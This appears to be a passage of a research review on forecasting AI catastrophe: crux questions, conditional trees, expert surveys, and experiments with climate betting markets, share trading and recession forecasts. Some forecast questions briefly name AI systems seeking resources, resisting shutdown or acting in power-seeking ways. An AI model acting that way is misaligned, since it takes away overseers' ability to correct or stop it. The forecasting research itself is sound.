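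Participants also expected to learn nothing from AI systems writing published review articles and best-selling apps, from a partisan split over AI, or from a US law requiring tests before release. The other two questions were about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek resources and resist being shut down. Both groups thought the idea mattered. But one question required only four peer-reviewed demonstrations, which the worried group already considered likely, and a participant remarked that they would not be difficult to produce. The METR question is about similar behaviour and scored much higher, so a score of zero can reflect a question's wording rather than its subject.

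Advances in what AI can do were mostly weak cruxes too. Learning the answer to a question about AI coding would remove about 0.5% of the median worried participant's uncertainty and none of the median sceptic's. The two groups had given the coding advance similar chances, 65% and 70%, so they disagreed little about it. The reductions in uncertainty were similar for a robot that could assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and slightly lower for AI solving new mathematical problems.

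Much faster growth mattered more, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. This was the most informative question for the worried group, removing about 9% of the median participant's uncertainty. Of the 22 participants, ten would become more worried if it happened, eight less worried, and four neither. Some thought such growth would prove that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of more dangerous AI to come. For the median pair, the answer would increase disagreement by about 5%. A bet on explosive growth, like the $300,000 one made in August 2026, may therefore not settle an argument about risk, because even people who agree about who won could draw opposite lessons.

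### Whose change of mind counts

Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, up from about 0.4% in 2022. The worried group's question was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say that their estimates had halved.

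The worried participants gave more weight to the sceptics' authorities than the sceptics gave to theirs. The median worried participant would learn something from superforecasters becoming alarmed, though much less than from alignment researchers becoming calmer. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers becoming calmer, seven would not change their views at all. One of them explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so their reasons for relaxing might be no more persuasive than their reasons for worrying.

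The question of whether alignment researchers would change their minds was the most divisive in the study. In the median pair, Riley put the risk at 30% and Claire at 0.0000001%. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to nearly 34% if they did not, while Claire's would stay the same either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33.

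Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to be treating a change of mind by people they respect as a sign of news than simply deferring to them. If forecasters they trust are alarmed in 2030, something has probably happened that would alarm them too. On this reading the question is informative but not very useful, because we learn from it that some evidence would persuade participants, but not what that evidence is. If everyone reasons this way, the group may also respond slowly even to good evidence, because each member is waiting for the others to change their minds.

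### How a conditional tree works

To find better questions, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters one at a time, for about an hour each. They asked them to build conditional trees, which are simple diagrams of events that would make a long-run outcome more or less likely. Thirteen of the experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%.

Each interview began with the long-run question of whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. The interviewee gave a probability, then thought of an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would substantially change that probability. This event became the first branching point of the tree, which traced one path by which the danger might become visible. Supposing that the event had happened, the interviewee gave a new probability of extinction and looked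 for a second, stronger sign by about 2050, then a third by about 2070. People who expected AI to advance quickly could choose earlier dates.

Most of the events were too vague to resolve, so a team of writers turned them into 75 questions with detailed criteria. Eight superforecasters from the adversarial collaboration spent about a minute on each. They then spent around 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist, and also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews that they rated in full were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in forty if the two kinds were equally informative.

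The ninefold improvement is still modest in absolute terms, since the interview questions for 2030 would remove about 1.2% of a forecaster's uncertainty on average. The questions they were compared with also weren't designed for this purpose, because people on forecasting sites usually ask about events that interest them for their own sake. One popular question, about a long-running bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by passing for human in conversation, would remove 0.3%.

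Individual respondents had a large effect on the rankings. The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from voting, moving around, accessing their money or using the internet. It averaged 3.6% of the maximum, but scored 25% for one superforecaster. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Everyone else thought the event more likely and would have changed their estimates much less. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant differences between individual questions on the shortlist.

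They also gave eleven worried experts random selections of questions from the shortlist. The question the experts rated highest was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. It scored nearly 15% of the maximum for them and 0.4% for the superforecasters. A yes would have made the experts more worried on average. It would have made the superforecasters slightly less worried, probably because they assumed that no aligned AGI meant no AGI at all.

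Guessing what would inform someone else was difficult. To save the experts' time, colleagues who knew their views well helped choose the shortlist of questions for them. As a check, the researchers added a few questions picked at random from the bottom half of the ranking. One of these, about AI systems buying goods and services on their own, ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

Seven superforecasters then considered all sixteen combinations of answers to four of the best questions. The four events were the loss of access to voting and money, cheap pathogens capable of causing extinction, a developer shutting down a power-seeking AI, and AI accidentally killing more than a million people without an effective response. The group's average estimate of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise almost elevenfold, to about 10%, if all four events happened, and fall to about 0.3% if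 none did. A series of disasters would therefore bring these sceptics, on average, to roughly the estimate that many worried people already hold. But the last of these events might not occur until 2050, when it would be too late to argue about how to prevent such disasters.

### Slow and fast progress

Most questions in these two studies were about single events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey that covered AI progress as a whole. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and was the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

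Respondents considered two versions of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. They then gave the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's answers were:

| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
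|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists both explained the difference by saying that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If one happens, some of these experts may take it as a sign of worse to come, while others may expect it to lead to regulation.

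The fivefold difference by 2100 does not necessarily contradict the 2023 finding that capabilities were weak cruxes, because the questions are not comparable. In the rapid scenario, AI transforms nearly all work, whereas each earlier question was about one achievement. The catastrophe in LEAP is also much less extreme than extinction. Many sceptics in 2023 thought AI was far more likely to kill most people than to kill everyone, with a median forecast of 1% for the death of more than 60% of humanity before 2100.

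A fivefold difference is also less informative than it sounds. Someone who shares the median expert's two figures, considers the two scenarios equally likely and ignores everything in between has an overall estimate of 6%. Learning which scenario came true would remove about 7% of their uncertainty. That is more than most of the questions from 2023 would remove, but even a person who knew in 2030 exactly how fast AI had progressed would still have most of their uncertainty about 2100.

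The experts gave both figures in the same survey, which may have encouraged them to make the two scenarios look different, and none of them had seen either scenario happen. The institute came closer to observing a real change in a 2025 study of biological risk, because the event its forecasts depended on did happen. The median expert in biology or biosecurity put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most experts thought this would not happen until after 2030. But when the testing organisation SecureBio gave the questions to teams of virologists, it found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already did as well as the best team.

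By the experts' own estimates, the risk was therefore about five times as high as they had believed when they answered. A government can use that information without waiting for experts to announce that they have changed their minds. But the experts gave the 1.5% figure for a hypothetical future, so it cannot show whether they raised their estimates when they heard the news or decided that the test had been easier than they thought.

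### Quick answers and real changes of mind

There are good reasons to doubt that people would revise their beliefs as they say. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked twice about "escalating warning shots", two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. When the worried group spent ten minutes on the question, the median participant said that such events would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of it, the median answer was 17%, below their starting estimate. One participant gave 90% and another 6%. If fifty more minutes can change whether people expect their estimate to rise or fall, their answers are a poor guide to what they will think after living through the event.

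Worried participants mostly said that new AI policies would not change their estimates much. But three of them lowered their estimates during the project because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. They had underestimated how much this kind of news would affect them, at least in the weeks when it was fresh.

Very low probabilities make the problem worse. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and would raise it to 1% if a certain event happened. A question about that event is worth about 2% of the maximum if they give the event a 1% chance, and about 11% if they give it a 5% chance. Few people could reliably tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance in ten minutes, yet the difference is enough to move a question from the middle of the ranking to the top. Rosenberg and colleagues used people's other answers to calculate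 what they would believe if the event did not happen, rather than asking them, so any mistakes in those answers carried over. They also had to discard 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, because the numbers contradicted each other.

Thinking about the questions may change what people believe. Between the main conditional-tree survey in July 2023 and the survey on combinations in early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters raised their estimates of the probability of extinction about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether events or working through sixteen possible futures had persuaded them. Both changes were larger than most of the shortlisted questions were expected to produce.

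Most of the 2023 questions resolve in 2030, when the institute will learn which group forecast the decade better. It has not settled how much more people should then trust that group's forecasts about 2100.

### Checking questions against market prices

Dai and colleagues looked at price movements instead of stated beliefs. For CruxBench, published in September 2026, they took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked eight language models to propose one crux for each that would resolve within a given 30-day period. Every model saw the same news articles, up to ten per question. Another AI model later worked out whether and when each crux had resolved. The researchers then compared the main question's average price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved with its average in the 24 hours after. The more the price had moved, the higher the crux scored. A crux that could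 not be resolved scored zero, so that models gained nothing by being vague.

Prices in a busy market move all the time, so the researchers compared the models with a baseline that used randomly chosen moments. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 beat the baseline only narrowly, and the scores of the weaker models were statistically indistinguishable from it. More capable models proposed better cruxes, with a correlation of 0.90 between the scores and separate measures of general ability, so newer models may well do better. Cruxes from the higher-scoring models also helped other forecasters predict the main outcome.

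The test itself may explain part of the poor result. Traders often learn the answer to a question gradually. If a central bank hints for weeks that it will cut interest rates, the price of a related question will have moved long before the announcement, and a crux about the cut will score badly even though it was informative. Unrelated news on the same day can also make a useless crux look good. Errors from unrelated news should matter less across hundreds of questions, but gradual learning pushes scores down, and adding more questions does not correct that.

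Still, the result is discouraging for the larger project. The models were choosing cruxes for questions that would resolve within months, while traders had money at stake and relevant news arrived every day. If informative questions are hard to find there, they are unlikely to be easier to find for an event that may be 75 years away. Researchers also couldn't simply repeat the exercise for AI catastrophe, because they would need a trustworthy market price for the long-run question. Hanson's reasons for doubting markets on slow questions, and on disasters that would prevent anyone from collecting, apply fully here.

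## Experiments in which people bet, trade or compete to forecast

Researchers can test whether betting changes bettors' minds by randomly choosing who takes part, surveying everyone before and after, and comparing the two groups. Stated cruxes and market prices don't show whether this happens. Several teams have run such experiments on climate change, another subject on which people disagree about a danger mostly decades away but can bet on related measurements that arrive every week.

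### Two climate betting markets

Most people lose nothing by being wrong about climate change, because the worst harm will fall on later generations. *Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming* (Cerf, Matz and MacIver, 2023) reports two experiments designed to give people a financial stake in being right. Americans in the experiments received $20 to bet on events that global warming influences.

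Study 1, in autumn 2018, included 70 people who said global warming was happening and 73 who said it wasn't. The researchers randomly assigned about half of each group to a betting market, while the rest did nothing between the two surveys. One bet was on whether methane levels in October would be the highest on record. Participants bet against each other. If one offered 60 cents on "yes", the bet took effect only when someone else put 40 cents on "no", and the winner took the dollar.

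Two months later, the bettors were no more concerned about climate change than the control group (a difference of −0.005 points on a seven-point scale). The study was small, so this is weak evidence that betting has no effect. The reported standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, is 0.015 points, but the paper's other statistics fit a figure about ten times as large. If the larger figure is right, Study 1 could easily have missed the change of 0.12 points that Study 2 later found.

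Bettors who won more bets became more concerned, by about 0.007 points per bet won. The accepted manuscript, Cerf, Matz and Maciver's *Participating in a climate prediction market can increase concern about global warming*, also reports that concern fell among unsuccessful bettors, but the published version omits this. In a market where every bet has a winner and a loser, these effects could cancel out, leaving average concern unchanged.

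The link between winning and becoming more worried was equally strong among believers and sceptics. This is odd if the results of bets work as evidence, because a sceptic who wins by betting against a record has gained a reason to stay sceptical. Perhaps winners were in a better mood, or people who follow the news closely both bet well and became more worried. The experiment randomly assigned people to enter the market, but who won was not random. The control group did nothing, so the experiment also could not show whether winning bets on football would have had the same effect.

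Study 2, in the summer of 2022, had a better control group and many more participants. The researchers recruited 1,754 people, then removed 134 who answered carelessly and 615 whose concern was already at or near the top of the scale. They randomly assigned 524 of the remaining 1,005 to a climate market and 481 to a market in sports and entertainment. Participants received an email about a new bet every morning for 35 days. One bet was on whether California would have more than 5,500 wildfires by August 8. The betting page listed the source that would settle the question and, where possible, showed a graph of past figures. People could skip the bet or stake between one cent and one dollar.

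The climate bettors finished ahead of the sports bettors on all three of the main measures:

| Measure | Difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about climate change | 0.12 points out of 7 | 0.08 |
| Support for action | 0.13 points out of 7 | 0.09 |
| Knowledge of climate | 1.58 more correct answers out of 20 | 0.52 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. An increase of 0.08 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 53% of it, and an increase of 0.52 would move them above about 70%. The rise in concern is the same as if one participant in eight had moved up by one point and the others had not changed. The result for support was the least secure. In a plain comparison of how much the two groups had changed, a difference that large would arise by chance about seven times in a hundred.

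"Concern" here also covers more than worry, because the four questions were about whether climate change is happening, whether humans cause it, how much risk it poses to humanity and whether it is a scam. Someone could score higher by accepting that the planet is warming without expecting worse consequences.

### Dropouts, wording and a short follow-up

These results leave out a third of the people in Study 2. Cerf and colleagues analysed only those who placed at least 15 bets, spent at least $10 and completed the final survey, which left 356 climate bettors and 308 sports bettors. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but they may no longer be comparable if different kinds of people leave each group. A sceptic who finds daily climate questions irritating might give up, while a similar sceptic in the other group keeps betting on sports. The climate group would then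 have lost its least persuadable members.

Similar proportions dropped out of the two markets (32% and 36%), and those who remained had similar characteristics at the start. This makes bias from dropout less likely, but the groups could still have differed in traits the survey didn't measure, such as how easily people get irritated. If the climate market had no effect on the 168 people missing from its results, the average effect on everyone assigned to it would be about 0.08 points instead of 0.12. The average effect would be zero if those people had become about a quarter of a point less concerned than their counterparts in the sports market.

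The researchers also chose the bets and tried to word them so that "yes" was the answer that fitted climate science. A participant who noticed this could have learned what the researchers believed without learning anything about the climate. When the researchers then asked for opinions about climate change, some people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The sports bettors had fewer clues about what those answers were.

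The outcomes of the bets make the rise in concern more puzzling. The researchers set the thresholds for the first bets too high, so almost all of them resolved the way a climate sceptic would have predicted. Participants bet more cautiously afterwards, but the climate group still ended up more concerned. Cerf and colleagues conclude that such a market can raise concern without being rigged, since any few weeks will now contain alarming weather. But if people became more worried while the early bets were resolving in the sceptics' favour, the outcomes of those bets probably didn't cause the worry. Five weeks of reading about wildfires and looking at graphs of carbon dioxide may have been enough to raise their concern.

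Many of the bets were also poor proxies for long-term climate change. Cerf and colleagues acknowledge that the Earth's temperature cannot change notably during a five-week market, and that some of their questions were about weather. The number of fires in California by early August depends heavily on wind, rain and luck, so it should hardly change a well-informed person's long-term beliefs.

Nobody knows how long the effect lasted, because the study's final survey went out two days after the last bet was settled. Participants also made some forecasts reaching years ahead. Those can eventually be checked for accuracy, but they won't show whether the participants are still more concerned.

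### Six weeks with energy shares

*Seeing Green* (Hanlon, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that avoided several of these problems. It gave people investments instead of bets. A share in an oil or solar company doesn't resolve as yes or no, but its price depends partly on climate policy, so its owner has a reason to follow the subject.

The researchers surveyed 3,806 Americans in the autumn of 2024 and randomly chose 2,406 of them to trade for six weeks. Half started with three renewable-energy investments, such as First Solar shares, and half with three fossil-fuel investments, such as ExxonMobil shares. Most portfolios were worth $50 or $100. About a fifth were "fantasy" portfolios, which paid nothing unless their owner won a draw. For the first three weeks people could trade only within the type they had received, and after that they could mix the two. At the end, the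 researchers paid them what their portfolios were worth.

To discourage people from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, the team measured attitudes in an anonymous survey with separate invitations and a different design. When asked what the trading exercise might be for, most traders thought it was about how people invest, and only 13 mentioned the environment or climate change. The analysis counted everyone assigned to trade, including the 16% who never did. This intention-to-treat effect tends to understate what trading does to those who actually trade, but it does not depend on who loses interest. 94% of the original participants answered the survey at the end of the six weeks.

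After three weeks, people assigned to trade scored 0.036 standard deviations higher on an index of support for climate action, which combined beliefs, policy views, personal decisions and donations. After six weeks, the difference was 0.065 when people with fantasy portfolios were included and 0.072 among those with real money at stake. The table shows how the real-money effect changed over the following eight months.

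| Effect of a real-money portfolio, in standard deviations | End of trading | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| Overall support for climate action | 0.072 | 0.038 |
| Belief that climate change is human-caused and serious | 0.044 | 0.010 |
| Support for government action | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| Support for action by business | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| Donating to a climate charity | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| Priority given to climate over other issues | −0.012 | −0.047 |

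About half of the overall effect remained after eight months. That remainder, 0.038, is statistically significant only on the one-sided test the researchers had planned in advance, which checks for an increase but not a decrease. On the usual two-sided test, the data are also compatible with no effect.

The individual rows are even less certain, but they suggest that policy views can change without a similar change in beliefs. The effect on support for government action held up fairly well, while the effect on beliefs about climate change itself nearly disappeared. Traders were also no more likely than others to rank climate above the economy, health care or immigration. Whether trading appears to have a lasting effect therefore depends on whether researchers ask about policy or about the danger.

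Hanlon and colleagues report larger effects among people who had supported climate action less at the start. At the end of trading, the effect was 0.086 in the less supportive half of the sample and 0.055 in the more supportive half. Eight months later, the figures were 0.068 and 0.014. The estimates are imprecise enough that chance could explain either difference, and the more supportive half had less room to rise.

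Even if the differences are real, trading brought the two halves only slightly closer. In the control group, they were about 1.4 apart on the same scale. Trading had narrowed that gap by about 0.03, or 2%, at the end of the six weeks and by about 4% eight months later. Almost everyone who disagreed about climate policy before the experiment would still have disagreed after it.

A short message can have an immediate effect similar to that of six weeks of trading with real money. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) tested ten well-known messages about climate change on more than 13,000 Americans. Hanlon and colleagues put the average effects of such messages at 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations, measured in the same survey in which people read them. The effect of trading was at the top of that range.

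The comparison is rough because the two studies asked different questions. It also slightly favors the messages, because the effect of trading appeared in a separate survey and partly lasted for months, while the megastudy did not establish how long the effects of messages last. None of the megastudy's messages increased donations, whereas traders were about 8% more likely, in relative terms, than the control group to give to a climate charity. But a message takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing, while each real portfolio cost $50 or $100, not counting the cost of the surveys.

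### Israeli and British voters

Saumitra Jha and the economist Moses Shayo had earlier used the same approach on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. According to The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, they randomly divided 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters into groups six weeks before the 2015 election. About 400 received Israeli shares, about 400 received Palestinian shares and 200 received vouchers for an index fund. The rest received nothing. Jha and Shayo encouraged the investors to trade once a week.

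By the end of the study, the traders were about five percentage points less likely than the control group to vote for Likud, the ruling right-wing party. They were four to six points more likely to vote for parties that wanted to restart peace talks, and more willing to accept specific concessions. The difference in voting preferences was still there a year later. Earlier research had found that living within range of Palestinian rockets raised the right-wing vote by two to six points, so a few weeks of trading had about as large an effect in the opposite direction.

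Jha and Shayo think most Israelis underestimated what the conflict was costing the economy because few of them were active investors. Share prices fall when violence seems likely and tend to rise when peace does, so traders saw those costs from week to week. If that is right, trading gave Israelis information they had lacked. Americans, who have argued about climate change for decades, may have had less to learn, which could be one reason the effects in *Seeing Green* were smaller.

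An experiment in Britain suggests that trading can also change opinions more generally. According to Hanlon and colleagues, Margalit and Shayo (2021) and Jha (2026) studied voters whom researchers had assigned to hold and trade financial assets before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The traders became more inclined towards economic self-reliance and more likely to vote to remain. Experiments in Israel and Mexico found that holding investments made people more trusting in general.

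These side effects make the results of *Seeing Green* harder to interpret, because its control group did not trade at all. People who become more trusting or start reading the financial press might favour government climate policy more, whatever shares they own. An extra group with shares in supermarkets or banks would have shown how much of the change came from following energy companies. Cerf and colleagues' sports market provided this kind of comparison, but they measured attitudes less carefully than *Seeing Green* did.

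### Forecasting tournaments and political moderation

Forecasting in a tournament takes more thought than holding a share, since people have to put a probability on each event. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, working with Tetlock, tested whether such forecasting makes people more moderate. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, explains that they recruited people for a tournament lasting several months and randomly assigned some to forecast and others to a control group. One question was whether President Trump would announce during his first 100 days that the US was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement.

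The forecasters ended up with more moderate views on various policies. They were also less inclined to assume the other side was full of extremists, which might help two hostile camps even if neither changed its mind about the facts.

In a summary of the research, the forecasting company Good Judgment compares non-forecasters with people who "actively engaged" in the tournament. If the analysis left out people who signed up but stopped taking part, it has the same weakness as the second climate market. People who keep forecasting for months are probably more open-minded than average to begin with.

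Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes attribute the change to epistemic humility, a greater awareness of how little one knows. Their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), groups tournaments with other exercises thought to have this effect, such as asking people to explain in detail how something works. People who try to explain a flush toilet or a health-care law usually find that they understand it less well than they had thought, and an influential 2013 study reported that this made their political views more moderate.

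*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three attempts to repeat that study, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. None of the key effects was statistically significant. This weakens one reason for expecting a tournament to work, though a tournament could still succeed where a single explanation fails, because it repeatedly shows people their mistakes over several months.

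Tournaments also expose people to other points of view. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen, 2023), an undergraduate thesis that Tetlock co-supervised, examined this exposure separately. In the study, 518 members of the public forecast matters such as carbon dioxide levels, American poverty and armed conflict one, two and twenty years ahead. They then read forecasts and reasons from five supposed teammates. Chen had adapted these from experts' answers, choosing similar ones for half the participants and varied ones for the rest.

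In one study, reading varied opinions did not make people's forecasts more accurate. Those who read similar opinions revised their forecasts more often and later rated conservatives more warmly. Everyone in the study made forecasts, so the effect of forecasting cannot be isolated, and the exercise lasted at most 90 minutes. Still, the results do not support the idea that seeing a range of forecasts is enough to make people more open-minded.

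### Why taking part might change opinions

Cerf and colleagues hoped that a market would make false beliefs expensive, but sceptics in Study 1 won about as many bets as believers and earned about as much. In Study 2, conservatives did as well as liberals. People can think that climate change is a scam and still make a sensible guess about next week's temperature. The amount people won in Study 2 had no detectable effect on how concerned they became.

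*Seeing Green* offers a cleaner test of whether winning matters, because people's first shares were assigned at random and had some influence on who made money. Hanlon and colleagues found no strong or consistent difference between people whose first shares did well and those whose shares did badly. A $100 portfolio also had about the same effect as a $50 one. These results make the link with winning in the first climate market look more like a coincidence, or a reflection of the kind of people who win bets.

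Financial self-interest does not explain much either. Support for climate policy rose by 0.057 standard deviations among owners of oil and gas shares, even though they had a financial reason to oppose it. It rose by 0.089 among people who started with renewable energy shares, so self-interest may have played a small part. In Israel, the effect was just as strong among participants who had sold all their shares before the election and no longer stood to gain financially from peace.

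People may simply have been thinking about the subject more. The fantasy portfolios help test this because their owners used the same trading site and saw the same companies, but had almost no money at stake. Their support for climate action rose by 0.035, about half as much as among people with real money. Hanlon and colleagues conclude that attention alone is not enough. However, the fantasy group had only about 500 members, so the true effect of the fantasy portfolios could be zero or as large as that of the real ones.

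The researchers favour a different explanation, that owning something gives people a reason to learn. Traders with real money read more financial news and relied less on social media and Fox News. They also became better at judging how much each energy company pollutes, and they retained some of that knowledge eight months later, although their reading habits had returned to normal. This evidence has two limitations. First, people chosen to trade were already about four percentage points less likely to get news from social media before the experiment, though the researchers could adjust for this difference. Second, active traders answered the pollution questions in their last trading survey, while the control group answered them in the survey about attitudes.

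Learning facts seems to have had only a modest influence on opinions. In the second climate market, knowledge rose by more than half a standard deviation, while concern rose by less than a tenth of one. The more successful bettors learned more than the others but did not become more concerned than them. One question in the final test was when a tropical storm gets its name, and knowing the answer gives people little reason to worry about the year 2100. A market rewards people for learning whatever settles the next bet, which may not be what matters for the long-run question.

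### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments asked anyone to bet on AI. The first climate market is probably the nearest parallel to the AI debate, because it brought together people from two opposed camps. Average concern did not change in that market. The second market did raise concern, but only after the researchers had excluded everyone who was already extremely worried. A similar rule in an AI experiment would exclude many of the people who most want to settle the argument.

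Cerf and colleagues suggest using such markets for other controversies in which both sides accept the same judge. AI questions can have a judge, such as a testing organisation or a government statistics office, but it can rule only on the proxy. With climate change, the researchers could count any rise in concern as a success because established science indicated which way opinions ought to move. On AI risk, a market that made everyone more worried might be correcting complacency or spreading a mistake, and nobody could tell which from the survey results.

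People would probably also learn different things from betting on AI than from betting on the climate. A climate sceptic may doubt that the planet is warming at all, so a month of temperature records can contradict something they believe. But the AI sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI this century, and weeks of research and argument barely changed their estimates of the risk. Members of the public may learn more from betting because they know less about AI.

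It is also unclear what moderation would mean. In politics, people who become less extreme move towards a recognisable centre, but the midpoint between a 0.1% and a 25% chance of catastrophe depends on how we calculate it. It is about 12.5% if we average the two numbers, and 1.6% if we take their geometric mean, which is about 16 times the lower estimate and one-sixteenth of the higher. Greater humility would presumably lead a sceptic to raise an estimate of 0.1%, but someone at 25% could reasonably raise or lower theirs.

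Giving people shares in AI companies would be the most direct way to repeat *Seeing Green*. Participants might well start reading about chips, data centres and regulation. But share prices mostly reflect expected profits, so participants would have little reason to study whether companies can keep very capable systems under control. A rising price could also mean that progress is speeding up, which some would welcome and others would fear.

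A better test would combine the strengths of the two climate experiments. Researchers would randomly assign people to bet on AI or on sports, measure their views in an apparently unrelated survey, and analyze the responses of everyone assigned, including those who stopped betting. They would ask about the probability of catastrophe and attitudes to regulation, then repeat the questions a year or more later. Two groups could bet on different AI questions, chosen at random from a long list, so that luck would partly determine which group saw more alarming results. Comparing these groups would come close to testing whether the results themselves change minds.

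The experiment would have to be large. If betting on AI moved opinions by 0.07 standard deviations, a simple comparison would need about 6,400 people, split into two equal groups, to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Measuring people's starting views carefully might reduce that to between 1,000 and 2,000. Researchers could recruit that many members of the public, but there are far fewer superforecasters and AI safety researchers. The best evidence about those two groups will probably come from following the same people as questions resolve.

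## Experiments in which people are shown economic and pandemic forecasts

Most people will never bet on AI or enter a forecasting tournament, but many will read someone else's forecast in the news. Economists study the effects of such forecasts through information-provision experiments, in which researchers show a fact or a forecast to randomly chosen people and see whether their beliefs and plans change. Economists have run many of these experiments on recessions and inflation, and other researchers ran similar ones during the COVID-19 pandemic.

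### Measuring how far people move

Researchers usually ask for a person's belief, show them a forecast and then ask again. The learning rate is how far the person moves, as a share of the distance between their first answer and the forecast:

learning rate = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (forecast − first answer)

Someone who puts the chance of a recession at 40%, reads a forecast of 10% and then says 30% has a learning rate of one third. They gave their earlier view twice as much weight as the forecast. Under Bayes' rule, people should move further when they trust the forecast more and when they were less sure of their earlier view.

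One person's learning rate is unreliable, because people also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Someone who typed 90% by mistake will probably give a lower number the second time, whatever forecast they saw. Researchers therefore compare people who started with similar beliefs but saw different forecasts. If half of them saw 35% and half saw 5%, and their second answers differ by 10 points on average, then a 30-point difference in forecasts has produced a 10-point difference in beliefs, which is again a learning rate of one third.

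Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, explain why it helps to ask people what they believe before giving them information. The same information can move people in opposite directions, and these changes can cancel out in the average. If an experiment showed everyone a 5% forecast of AI catastrophe, a sceptic at 0.1% should raise their estimate and a worried person at 25% should lower theirs. The average might hardly change even though the two estimates had moved much closer together.

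When people are asked twice, some may guess what the researchers want and say it, while others may repeat their first answer to look consistent. Haaland and colleagues report that studies testing for these problems have found little sign of them. They also point out that after people are shown a plain fact, their second answer mostly reflects whether they paid attention and trusted the source, whereas after a forecast it reflects how informative they thought the forecast was. The answer to an AI proxy is a fact, but what it implies about catastrophe is a matter of judgement, so an experiment would have to measure beliefs about both.

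### Two forecasts of a recession

*How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?* (Roth and Wohlfart, 2019) reports a survey from the summer of 2017 that asked 1,124 Americans with full-time jobs how likely the US economy was to shrink in the last quarter of the year. Their median answer was 40%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia had recently asked professional forecasters the same question, and their median answer was 15%.

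Each participant then saw a real forecast from one of those professionals. Some saw the most pessimistic forecast, which put the chance at 35%, and the rest saw one of the most optimistic, which put it at 5%. About ten minutes later, after questions on other subjects, they gave their estimates again. The two groups' estimates differed by about 10 percentage points, compared with 30 points between the forecasts, which is a learning rate of about one third.

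People's reactions varied widely around that average. Among those who saw the optimistic forecast, 69% moved part or all of the way towards it and 12% didn't move. Among those who saw the pessimistic one, 48% moved part or all of the way and 20% didn't move. Everyone else either moved past the forecast or went the other way. Roth and Wohlfart suspect that some of these people had mistyped an answer or had thought harder about the question the second time.

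Among people with a college degree, those who were surer of their first answer changed it less after seeing the forecast, as Bayes' rule requires. People without a degree gave the forecast about the same weight however confident they had been.

The results do not seem to be explained by people copying the number on the screen. In a later experiment, Roth and Wohlfart told some people that legal immigrants had made up 5% of the US population in 1970. This did not affect their recession forecasts, whereas a professional forecast of 5% had a large effect.

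Two weeks after the main survey, the researchers reached 737 of the participants again. The learning rate had fallen to about 40% of its original size. The 30-point difference between the two forecasts had moved people's beliefs by about 10 points within minutes, and about 4 of those points remained after two weeks.

### From the economy to one's own job

Roth and Wohlfart also asked about matters that the forecasts did not mention. For each 10-point rise in a person's estimate of the chance of a recession, their other estimates rose by these amounts:

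| Event in the next 12 months | Rise in its estimated chance |
|---|---|
| National unemployment goes up | 9 points |
| Unemployment in their county goes up | 5 points |
| They lose their job and don't find another within three months | 1.1 points |

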